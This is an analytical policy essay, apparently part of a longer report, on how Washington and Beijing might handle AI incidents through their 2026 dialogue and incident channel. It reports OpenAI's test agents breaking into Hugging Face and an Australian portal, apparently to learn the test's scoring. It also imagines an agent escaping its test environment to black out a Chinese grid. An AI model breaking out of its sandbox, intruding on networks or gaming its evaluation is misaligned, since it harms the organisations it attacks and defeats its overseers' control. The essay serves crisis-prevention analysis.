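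A government might also come to believe that its rival is about to gain a lasting lead. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, Donald Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Trump was confident that the United States was ahead, but some Chinese commentators argued that he had asked for talks on AI because he feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times 2026). Both governments could hold such fears at the same time, even if both were mistaken.

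This kind of crisis may have no clear starting point, because governments learn about a rival's progress gradually. Even a sudden advance need not cause a confrontation. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. It let selected organisations, none of them Chinese, use Mythos to strengthen their defences. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), calls this announcement the turning point in the effort to restart official talks. The case is encouraging, but it does not show how Beijing would react to a lead it thought was permanent.

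One side might also try to deny the other chips or models. An incident channel can do little about this, because the restriction is deliberate and there is no accident to explain. Denial can also worsen the fear that the other side's lead will last. A government that expects to fall further behind each year may decide it has to respond while it still can, which is the logic behind the Chinese saying about fighting earlier rather than later.

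### Three events of 2026

Measured against the three factors that define a political-military crisis, none of the year's three clearest tests was a full crisis:

| Event | Core interests | Time pressure | Prospect of fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| June: Washington restricts foreigners' access to Anthropic's strongest models | American security, with little direct effect on China | On Anthropic, not on Beijing | None |
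| July: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | None in dispute between the two governments | On the companies | None |
| 16 November: Washington restricts remote access to advanced chips | Security and technology on both sides | Some, with a summit three days away and trade deadlines approaching | None |

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Three days later the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public altogether. By mid-July, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, the government had lifted the controls on Fable but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

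Washington treated this as a security matter, fearing that foreign adversaries and non-state groups would get around Fable's safeguards, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of who would take part in AI talks on each side. But the order applied to foreigners in general, including citizens of American allies, and took little away from China in particular. Anthropic's chief executive had already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, lists many of that summer's quarrels over AI but not the order. Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so the omission is only weak evidence of what the Chinese government thought.

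The July intrusion is the best example so far of a system acting without authorisation. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined in, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

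Xiao writes that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the incident, and she uses the case to argue for cooperation. She does not blame Washington. Chinese experts may not be as relaxed about the next incident, because China was not the injured party in this one.

OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had also hacked into a government data portal in Australia, a close American ally, AFP reported in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. AFP quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who finds it unclear how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway" if agents got into Chinese or American infrastructure.

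The dates of the July attack show how difficult that would be. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and the company found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, an American official who called Beijing before 20 July to say it was an accident would have been guessing. He could honestly have said only that the government had not ordered an attack and was trying to find out what had happened.

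American officials can also be quick to assign blame. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who leads the AI talks for Washington, said on 20 November that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, according to Frudd. The attack on Hugging Face had come from American models. Asking first who is at fault is supposed to be a Chinese habit, but Bessent blamed Chinese models before any incident between the two countries had occurred.

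The chip rule came closest to a near crisis. On Monday 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent presented the rule as putting "the proper chip restrictions" in place (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed it, according to Global Times (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter.

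Beijing could have retaliated by letting its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire later that month. Instead, Xi went to the airport in Shenzhen on 18 November to welcome Trump with a hug, and said the next day that the two sides should keep disagreements from escalating. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, thinks Beijing saw the rule as the work of one faction in a divided administration. If so, Beijing had good reason to stay close to the president, who could still restrain that faction.

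China's response resembles its behaviour in 1999 and 2001, when its leaders objected formally but protected the relationship with Washington. But the case is a limited test, because the next step was not due to take effect until later. In 2024 Swaine adopted a broader definition of a crisis, which includes a severe disruption of relations. By that definition, the same rule could have led to a crisis if Beijing had cut off the minerals and Washington had responded with more controls.

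### How each side classifies AI dangers

The two governments would find it easier to handle an incident if they agreed in advance which kinds of events are dangerous. They already share some categories. China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists the misuse of AI in the nuclear, biological and chemical domains, according to the Asia Society, and American officials worry about the same kinds of misuse. In July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

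It is less clear who in Beijing would decide that an event belongs in one of these categories. The Asia Society counts at least eight ministries, agencies and other bodies with an interest in the matter, including the Ministry of State Security and the military, and finds that none clearly has the authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models.

Chinese officials cannot know how capable an AI model must be before Washington considers it dangerous, because the American tests are classified. An executive order of June 2026 created these tests, which measure hacking ability, and officials will use them to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Companies may give the government up to 30 days' access before they release such a model, but they do not have to.

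Knowing what a model can do would also not be enough. OpenAI was already testing its agents' hacking skills when they attacked Hugging Face, and it still took the company a week to connect them with the break-in. To issue an alert, the two governments would have to classify events as well as models. They might ask, for example, whether an AI system had left its authorised environment or entered a foreign government's network.

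Xiao suggests starting with the three groups of risks in the *International AI Safety Report*: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on employment. These groups are useful for planning talks, but officials facing an unexplained intrusion may be unable to tell misuse from malfunction for days, so they would also need a category for events that nobody yet understands.

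### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments had held official talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. Observers disagree about why the result was disappointing. MacCarthy and Schonander write that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The Asia Society instead thinks the American side relied on diplomats and White House staff who lacked technical capacity and authority over the models. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the talks as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, somewhat like earlier climate talks, while Washington had the narrower aim of managing risks to national security.

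Later in 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next US administration.

Trump and Xi agreed to try again at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent described the purpose narrowly, as sharing good practice so that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described it more broadly. He said the leaders had agreed on an "intergovernmental dialogue", and he wanted the two countries to work together so that AI served "the progress of human civilisation", Malay Mail (2026) reported. Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington had issued no equivalent statement when the Asia Society wrote its analysis. This fits a comparison of the two governments' accounts of the whole summit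 by Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations, who wrote that Washington "came away advertising deals" while Beijing advertised a doctrine.

Bessent had expected meetings to begin within four to eight weeks. But Quartz (2026) reported that in late July the two sides had not settled who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss. China wanted technical rather than political talks, although MacCarthy and Schonander had heard a rumour that it might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's top leaders. AI eventually came up at trade talks in New York on 20 September between Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in a single sentence.

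Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September with two commitments on AI, a regular dialogue and an incident channel. The governments published almost the same sentences about them. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces the American text, and the Chinese text is item seven of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026):

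| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also stated that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list of outcomes does not mention this agreement and uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The disagreement probably matters little, because ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the word "AI" and uses the new term for the same technology. But researchers have long used "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and a duty officer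 who read the American text in that sense could conclude that an ordinary AI failure did not qualify for the channel. The White House added to the uncertainty by saying that the term describes "the applicable emerging technologies" without naming them.

Many news reports call the channel a hotline, but neither text does. "Communication channel" could mean anything from a line between the presidents to a list of email addresses. The governments had only agreed to establish the channel, so in September it did not yet exist. In *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) say the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

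### The November meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the channel on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. The channel would let them alert each other directly to serious incidents.

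In two ways, this is more than the September texts promised. The word "serious" implies a threshold, and alerting implies that a government would report an incident without being asked. Bessent did not explain how serious an incident would have to be.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The Global Times reported that the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship.

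The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. But in the same interview he said the agreement covered "major" military actions and operations, which would leave smaller ones out. Xi's words about human control, as the Global Times reports them, are more general still and do not mention the armed forces. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" that day, though he had said in September that he was reluctant to add new ones. In late September his secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, had announced a new command for autonomous warfare.

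If the agreement is as Bessent described it, it goes well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Like that statement, it is something each leader could affirm without depending on the other to comply. But it would not help much during an incident, because a government that suspects an attack will also suspect that a human was involved.

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Reports from Shenzhen up to 22 November describe what the leaders said about AI, but they don't mention a separate session of experts or the opening of the channel. The two governments may regard the presidents' conversation as the exchange, since Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. The presidents expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

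### What the two governments have not settled in public

The published agreements leave out most of what an official would need to know to use the channel. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that the real questions were "who sits at each end" and whether the text defines an incident. He wondered if a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count. A market crash might be an accident that harms both countries, whereas a government reporting a stolen model would be making an accusation.

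There is also no published rule on what a government must do after it learns of an incident. It might have to report its own failures, or it might only be able to ask about the other side's. Reporting its own would be more useful, but it would be embarrassing and could help an adversary find weaknesses. The texts do not specify how quickly the other side must reply or whether military systems are included. The defence telephone link has procedures for most of these matters, but Beijing still refused a call on it in 2023.

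Staffing may be the hardest part. The Asia Society and Xiao both write of an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who understand the most advanced models are not the people who can make decisions for their governments. In Washington, much of the expertise is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, which tests companies' models but cannot stop a release. Its position is also insecure. The White House forced out its new director in April 2026 after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has run secret tests of Anthropic's models since 2024, but only for nuclear and radiological risks. Bessent has the president's trust, but his staff is small and the Treasury has little experience with AI.

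In both countries, companies, universities and specialist groups know more about AI than the government does. OpenAI, rather than a government agency, worked out what had happened in July. An American alert to Beijing would therefore depend on how quickly a company noticed a problem and told the government, but the published agreement does not mention companies.

### What the proposals are for

Specialists have proposed several designs for the channel, and they disagree mostly about its purpose. Ruhl wanted it to stop an accident from escalating. He modeled it on the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 and a 1971 agreement under which the two sides would tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI version could use existing lines, and he thought it might also include advance notice of major training runs or new military AI systems. Advance notice would partly address the fear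 of a lasting lead, because each government would face fewer surprises. But it is much less likely than the rest of his plan, since neither side will want to announce when it is about to get ahead.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want a standing body that meets whether or not anything has gone wrong. It would have four tasks:

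- agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
- regularly share information about risks, incidents and each country's rules;
- set up procedures for notifying each other of an incident;
- consult after an incident and review what happened.

A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world. The proposal is modelled on the maritime agreement of 1998 because meetings under that agreement have continued for so long on a narrow subject. The choice is reasonable, although Beijing cancelled those meetings in 2022 and could do the same here. Of the four tasks, the work on definitions would best survive a cancellation. The review is the most ambitious task, but it need not be a joint investigation, which was unrealistic after the embassy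 bombing. METR published its findings about the July attack, and Washington could give Beijing a similar report without opening a company's systems to Chinese officials.

Kelly and colleagues also emphasise routine, arguing in their title that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis.

MacCarthy and Schonander want less than any of these. Writing in July, before the two governments agreed on a channel, they proposed that technical experts meet regularly to discuss testing models and reducing risks, with neither side offering or asking for concessions. They disagreed with Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who hoped for agreements that would place some limits on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. They also thought it too early for the crisis mechanism with agreed red lines that the analyst Paul Triolo had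 suggested. At most, they thought, the two sides might promise to contact each other about urgent matters between meetings. The September agreement went further on communication but contains no red lines or limits on development.

Xiao's plan for emergencies is also modest. She proposes that the relevant agencies on each side name emergency contact points, which could later grow into a crisis mechanism. Her list of events to report includes major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by advanced models, serious AI-enabled cyber events and failures that affect critical infrastructure. An American specialist could agree with nearly all of the plan so far.

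The Brookings paper recommends keeping export controls completely separate from the talks, and notes that even McGuire, who favours tighter controls, agrees. Xiao, by contrast, thinks progress depends on some political confidence, and she asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Her view is close to Beijing's position in the military talks, where it wants to discuss what causes crises as well as how to manage them. An analyst named Teng gave China Daily a different Chinese view, saying that the two countries could limit cooperation to shared risks, as Washington and Moscow did during the Cold War, and calling this "responsible self-protection".

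Washington tested Xiao's advice in November, when it issued the chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The presidents still met and discussed AI, which suggests the dialogue can survive more friction than she feared. But two leaders who want a successful summit have strong reasons to overlook a quarrel. The Brookings plan requires the cooperation of technical officials in Beijing, who would need permission to share anything useful and may be more cautious after a new round of restrictions.

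The separation would be hard to maintain in any case. Bessent leads both the trade negotiations and the AI talks, his department helped draft the November curbs, and he raised AI with He Lifeng at a meeting about trade. A Chinese official who contacted him about an AI incident would be speaking to one of the people responsible for the chip controls.

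## How the two approaches would meet in a crisis over AI capabilities

An official alerted to an AI incident would have little experience to draw on. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, complained that there are still no concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a war.

Two hypothetical cases can fill a little of this gap. In the first, an AI system does damage that nobody ordered. In the second, one government wants the other to stop, although nothing has gone wrong yet. Past confrontations support some of the steps in these cases, and the rest are inference.

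### An American agent in a Chinese power grid

Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent can hack. The agent escapes from the test environment and gets into the control systems of a grid operator in eastern China. It changes some settings, a substation shuts down, and part of a city loses power for two hours. Nobody dies, and there is no crisis over Taiwan at the time.

The operator's engineers would probably discover the intrusion before anyone in Washington did. In 1999 and 2001, the US government knew within hours that its own aircraft were involved. In July 2026, however, OpenAI did not trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. If the operator is as slow, Washington will have nothing to tell Beijing for days while Beijing investigates an unknown intruder.

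Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect a government, because breaking into a power grid makes sense as preparation for war but would be strange for a company to do. The PLA textbook's list of eight signals includes attacks on information systems, so an officer trained on it might take the blackout for a deliberate American warning. This is inference, but Xiao also worries that governments may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from an attack, and could retaliate for an accident.

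Beijing would probably not call in these first hours. A call would reveal to the suspected attacker what the engineers had found, and Chinese leaders usually want to agree on who is to blame before they make contact, as their silences in 1999 and 2001 suggest. But the Quincy Institute's manual reports that Chinese procedures now put more emphasis on early contact at several levels. So a Chinese engineer might be able to ask an American counterpart a technical question while the leaders were still deliberating, if the two already knew each other.

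Suppose the company recognises the agent as its own ten hours after the blackout and tells the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the Commerce Department, and Washington wants to alert Beijing. But neither government had said publicly by mid-November who would staff the AI channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

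Washington would offer facts, an assurance that nobody intended the intrusion, and technical help. The facts would be easiest to provide, since the company could say when the test began and which network addresses the agent used. The assurance would take longer. Before officials could say that no American agency was responsible, they would have to ask the agencies that break into foreign networks, which might not want to answer. If one of those agencies had its own secret access to the same grid, Chinese investigators might find it while looking for the agent, and a true statement about the agent would then look like a lie. There is no past case against which to test this.

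Even without such a discovery, Beijing might not believe the assurance. American and Chinese experts faced a similar problem in an unofficial exercise, which a former senior American official described anonymously in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). In the exercise, a weapon belonging to one imaginary country hit a plane and killed a pilot from another, and the weapon's owner had to show that an algorithm had gone wrong. The participants soon recognised that in a tense relationship nobody would believe this unless the owner had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and on showing others how it tested its systems. The official thought the exercise had taught the Chinese side that principles were not enough. No Chinese account of the exercise seems to be public, but the result is consistent with China's response to the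 embassy bombing, which Chinese leaders never accepted was an error.

The technical help might include the passwords the agent had stolen, a way to shut it down and a description of the software flaw it had used. Beijing would probably take the information but refuse any visitors, including American engineers who wanted to inspect the control room. Similarly, Chinese players in the simulations behind the manual would let foreigners search for missing airmen in areas that China claims, but not recover the aircraft. Any tools the agent had left on the operator's computers would be valuable to Chinese intelligence, as the EP-3 was, but could be copied in minutes.

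By the end of the first day, Beijing would probably demand that Washington accept responsibility, apologise and end the activity. It made similar demands in 2001. Ending the activity could mean stopping this one test, which would be easy because the company would already have done so. Beijing might also want an end to all tests of hacking agents on internet-connected computers, or to American spying on Chinese infrastructure. Washington would certainly refuse to end the spying, just as it refused to give up its surveillance flights.

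People in the city would know that the power had failed, but not why. Beijing could keep the cause secret for some time, since it controlled the news quite well after the 2001 collision. The story would more likely come out in the United States, through the company's staff or Congress. American officials would then feel they had to say something at once, as Pacific Command did in 2001. They would probably stress that the damage was small and accidental, which would sound to Beijing like an excuse. If the president telephoned Xi Jinping that day, the call could push Xi into a harder public position than his officials had yet chosen.

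By the tenth day the two governments would probably have agreed on some wording. Washington could follow the model of the EP-3 letter and say it was very sorry for the blackout and for the entry into a Chinese network, without saying that the United States had attacked anyone. The company could go further by apologising outright and paying for the damage, which no private company could have done in the crises of 1999 and 2001.

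However, Beijing might not let Washington use the company to avoid responsibility. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreigners' access to its models, and the company complied. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why Washington controls who may use a model but not what the model does.

The investigation would take much longer. In 2001 Washington was in a hurry because China held 24 Americans, but here Beijing would hold nothing Washington urgently wanted back. The argument over causes could continue for months, as it did after the embassy bombing, without doing much harm if both leaders wanted good relations.

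The most dangerous possibility is that another copy of the agent is still at work when Washington says the incident is over. About 700 agents took part in the July attack. A second alarm on the third day would convince many people in Beijing that the Americans were lying. The 1999 bombing and the 2001 collision were single events, so neither shows what Chinese leaders do when the harm continues after an apology. A death, such as that of a hospital patient during the blackout, would make the crisis much harder to manage. Xi would be more likely to take charge himself, and Beijing would probably demand that Washington punish somebody, as it did in 1999.

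### A Chinese agent in an American power grid

If a Chinese company's agent caused the same blackout in Ohio, Americans would be inclined to suspect the Chinese state. Since 2023, American agencies have accused a Chinese state group they call Volt Typhoon of hiding in the networks of American utilities, so investigators who found a Chinese program in a control room would think of that group first.

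The 2023 balloon incident is the best guide to what would follow. Washington would probably announce a conclusion early, appeal to sovereignty and cancel one or two meetings. Congress would demand retaliation, and the Commerce Department could restrict the company within days. Beijing would say it was checking the reports, then call the intrusion a civilian accident, express regret and ask for calm. It might also be slow to learn the truth, because the company and local officials would be afraid to report it.

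Beijing could also misjudge how serious the matter was. The manual's simulations suggest that Chinese leaders may not understand how threatening it looks when their hackers enter American infrastructure during a crisis, even if they only mean to gather information.

Open models complicate the reversed case further. As MacCarthy and Schonander point out, nearly all of China's models are open source, so anyone can download and modify them without the developer's knowledge. A criminal in a third country, or in the United States, could have built the agent from a Chinese model. Beijing might then be telling the truth when it denied responsibility, but it would have no way to prove it.

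The two versions would be similar in many ways, since the injured government would blame the other, which would say it was an accident. But there would probably be two differences. Washington would keep calling while it was angry, as it did in 2023, and Beijing might not. Beijing would want an acknowledgement before it treated the matter as settled, while Washington would be more likely to impose sanctions and resume talks without an apology. Those sanctions might then outlast the dispute and give Beijing a new grievance.

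### What joint exercises have tested

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua University have done the longest-running joint work on AI crises, holding 14 rounds of unofficial talks since October 2019. *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a Brookings paper by several participants, describes the scenarios used in the talks.

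Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of the scenarios, said they began as simple hypotheticals. They included the accidental use of an AI-enabled conventional weapon, disinformation, and AI and the use of nuclear weapons. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and each learned from the other's proposals what the other feared. When they later met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same teams to study how an AI mistake could escalate a conventional war. Schneider made sure nobody could tell which country had the accident.

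Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist who participated, said that nobody wanted events to get out of control and that almost everyone kept insisting on human control. Schneider said the games also exposed disagreements and misperceptions, but she did not describe them in detail.

Exercises with mixed teams and unnamed countries are a good way to get people talking, but they remove most of what would make a real incident difficult. A Chinese player on a mixed team doesn't represent a country that has been harmed or answer to its public, so the exercise cannot show whether he would demand an apology. The simulations behind the Quincy Institute's manual are better evidence of how Americans and Chinese react to each other, but the manual treats AI mainly as a tool that could speed up decisions or give leaders false confidence.

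We learn less about Beijing from other games on AI and a US–China crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compares people with language models in a game where players advise the American president while a carrier group faces Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Nobody plays the Chinese leadership. In *AI GONE AWRY Game*, Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas asked people from government, the military, industry and universities how to use a new AI tool in a Taiwan crisis. That game ran from August 2023 to November 2024, and its summary mentions no Chinese players.

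There seems to be no published exercise in which Americans and Chinese played out either a civilian agent's intrusion into a power grid or a crisis over a lasting lead in AI.

### A demand to halt

In the second case, Chinese intelligence agencies report that an American company is a few months from building an AI system that can do most AI research by itself. Chinese leaders conclude that American systems will then improve too quickly for China ever to catch up. They demand that the US government halt the project.

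Nearly everything in this case is inference, because no government has made such a demand about AI. The evidence would be poor. Spies might report unusual purchases of chips, heavy electricity use, or a company that had suddenly stopped publishing its research, all of which have innocent explanations. Governments and experts also misjudge how far ahead one country is in AI. Xiao describes Silicon Valley's shock in the summer of 2026 at how close Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had come to the best American ones.

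Beijing would probably begin with a private warning, as it did in 1950 and 1965. American officials, who tend to treat early Chinese warnings as bluffs when no forces have moved, would reply that the research was legal, private and not directed at China, and would propose talks. Talks would be sensible in most crises, but here each week of them would give the company another week to work, so Beijing could see an American offer to keep talking as a trick to gain time. Beijing would then be tempted to set a deadline, contrary to the rules of prudence.

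The kind of statement of regret that settled the EP-3 dispute would not work here. In 2001 a pilot had died and a plane had landed without permission, so Washington could say it was sorry for both without giving up its flights. In this case nobody has been harmed. Beijing is complaining about what the Americans intend to do, and Washington cannot express regret for that while going ahead with it. An apology also would not reduce the danger Beijing fears. Beijing wants the activity itself to end, much as it demanded an end to the flights in 2001 without success.

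Limiting the demand would also be difficult. Beijing could ask the company to postpone one large training run, but the company might make the same progress by running many smaller experiments or by using its existing models for research. A halt broad enough to prevent this would have to cover several companies and would require inspectors in their data centres. It would also need an end date, but a one-month pause would hardly reassure Beijing, and a pause that lasted until China caught up would require Washington to give up its lead.

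Meanwhile, each side would take precautions. Washington might move the researchers to a guarded site and tighten its chip controls to prevent theft. To Beijing, this would look like Washington taking over the project and trying to make the American lead permanent. Analysts have already described November's chip curbs as a threat to the truce between the two countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Beijing might step up its hacking of American companies to find out how close they were, and Washington would suspect that China was preparing to steal or sabotage the system. If either government called for a pause on safety grounds, the other would suspect that it wanted time to catch up.

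The manual describes a fear among some Chinese that Washington will close off so many of their options that doing nothing would be worse than resisting or escalating. A permanent American lead in AI would be a clear example of what they fear.

Washington could also make the demand, if it thought China was about to pull ahead. It would have more economic leverage, since China still wants American chips. But according to the manual, many Chinese already see the United States as a declining power determined to hold China back. An American order to stop would confirm this view, and a Chinese leader who obeyed it would look weak at home.

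In the closest historical case, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964, before China could test a bomb, and sounded out Moscow about joint action. They decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb a month later. The Soviet Union made a similar inquiry about those facilities in 1969 and also did not attack. These cases suggest that a government may accept a rival's breakthrough rather than start a war for uncertain gains. But the United States still had an enormous nuclear advantage in 1964, so it could risk waiting. A government that expected to fall permanently behind might consider waiting too dangerous.

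Beijing may also be less likely to make such a demand than this case assumes. In the Brookings discussion, the moderator, Ryan Hass, said that Chinese participants had been more sceptical than Americans about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at thinking in general. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University said that many Chinese researchers and companies concentrated on practical uses instead. People who doubt that AGI is near have little reason to fear that a rival will reach it first and win permanently. But Xiao reports that the head of DeepSeek and a founder of Z.ai, two leading Chinese AI companies, have recently discussed AGI in public, so this scepticism may be fading.

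If the crisis occurred, most likely Washington would refuse, Beijing would retaliate with trade measures and speed up its own research, and the two would argue for months about how large the lead was. Military escalation would become more likely if Beijing believed the new system could disable its nuclear forces.

### Shared fears, private companies and secrets

Both cases assume that the two governments see AI mainly as a source of advantage or attack, but the governments may also see losing control of it as a shared danger. Xi has recently named "technological loss of control" as a particular concern, and China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to Karson and Koh. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that a co-founder of Anthropic found the results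 similar to his company's. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, suggest that the two countries could come to see themselves as "co-risk bearers".

This shared fear would help most in the power grid case, once Beijing believed that the agent had acted alone. Engineers on both sides would then want the same thing, though the two governments would still have to settle who should apologise. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings talks, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the talks rest on "mutual interest", not mutual trust. On the first day of an incident, the two governments would likewise have to cooperate before they trusted each other's explanation.

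The same fear could offer a way out of the second case. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom MacCarthy and Schonander cite, recommends "parallel" action, in which each government does what it thinks wise for its own safety, without requiring the other to act too. An American company might postpone a dangerous training run because of worrying results in its own tests, and Beijing could announce similar limits for Chinese companies. Neither government would have to give in to a demand. But the leader would lose more from a pause than the follower, and each side would still wonder what the other was doing in secret.

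Private companies would cause trouble in both cases. As Edelman says, no state has a monopoly on AI. Washington would depend on a company to report its own AI agent, and the company's lawyers might advise against it. In China the government has more power over companies, but their managers have more to fear from reporting a failure. Companies may make a settlement easier, since a company can apologise, pay compensation and dismiss people without committing its government to anything. They would help less in the second case, because a government that says it cannot stop a company will not reassure anyone.

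An honest report could also reveal what a country's AI systems can do. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) calls a similar risk of unofficial talks "unintended capabilities disclosure". If Washington explained that an agent had found an unknown flaw in a grid's software without human help, Beijing would learn about both the agent and the flaw, and could use the flaw against other countries with the same software. This is a strong reason to keep a first notice short, but not to withhold it, because the Chinese operator would already have records of the intrusion. A notice giving only the time, the network addresses and the way to stop the agent would add little to them.

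### What the two governments could prepare

The power grid case suggests that the first message should give facts without admitting fault. Karson and Koh propose a voluntary channel for factual, technical information, in which neither side would discuss blame. The US State Department could run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and China's foreign ministry could run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. Karson and Koh hope these civilian agencies would be less exposed to political quarrels than the two militaries.

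Such a message may disappoint Beijing, because its leaders want to discuss responsibility first. The proposal also leaves clearly hostile acts by states to other channels, but the receiving government may need days to find out whether an intrusion is a hostile act by a state. A government that has already decided it is under attack may not use the channel when it would help most. It would be better to let either side report an event of unknown cause.

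The two governments could deal with part of the first problem by agreeing in advance on a sentence, in both languages, that expresses regret for the damage, promises an investigation and leaves the cause open. They would have to choose the Chinese word for regret carefully, since *yihan* might be too weak for Beijing and *daoqian* too strong for Washington. Sending the sentence in the first hours could stop a quarrel from growing, but it would lose some of its value by being standard. In 2001 Beijing could present "very sorry" as a concession it had won, which it could not do with a sentence that Washington had to send anyway. A serious incident would probably still need its own letter.

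Named technical contacts would give an engineer in Beijing someone to ask before the leaders had agreed on a position. Karson and Koh want the two sides to exchange routine messages to keep the channel working. The contacts would need permission in advance to answer simple questions, or a Chinese official would be afraid to say anything. They might also lack influence over the decision-makers. Specialists change jobs, so a list of contacts that nobody had updated for a year would be of little use in a crisis such as a blackout.

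The two governments could also agree on what should happen during the first day:

1. The duty officer who receives an alert confirms within an hour that it has arrived. He does not need to answer it.
2. Each side says whether it is investigating, without giving a cause.
3. If one side's AI system may be responsible, it sends the technical details needed to find and stop the system.
4. Both sides may tell the public that a disruption has occurred, but they do not publicly blame anyone for 24 hours.
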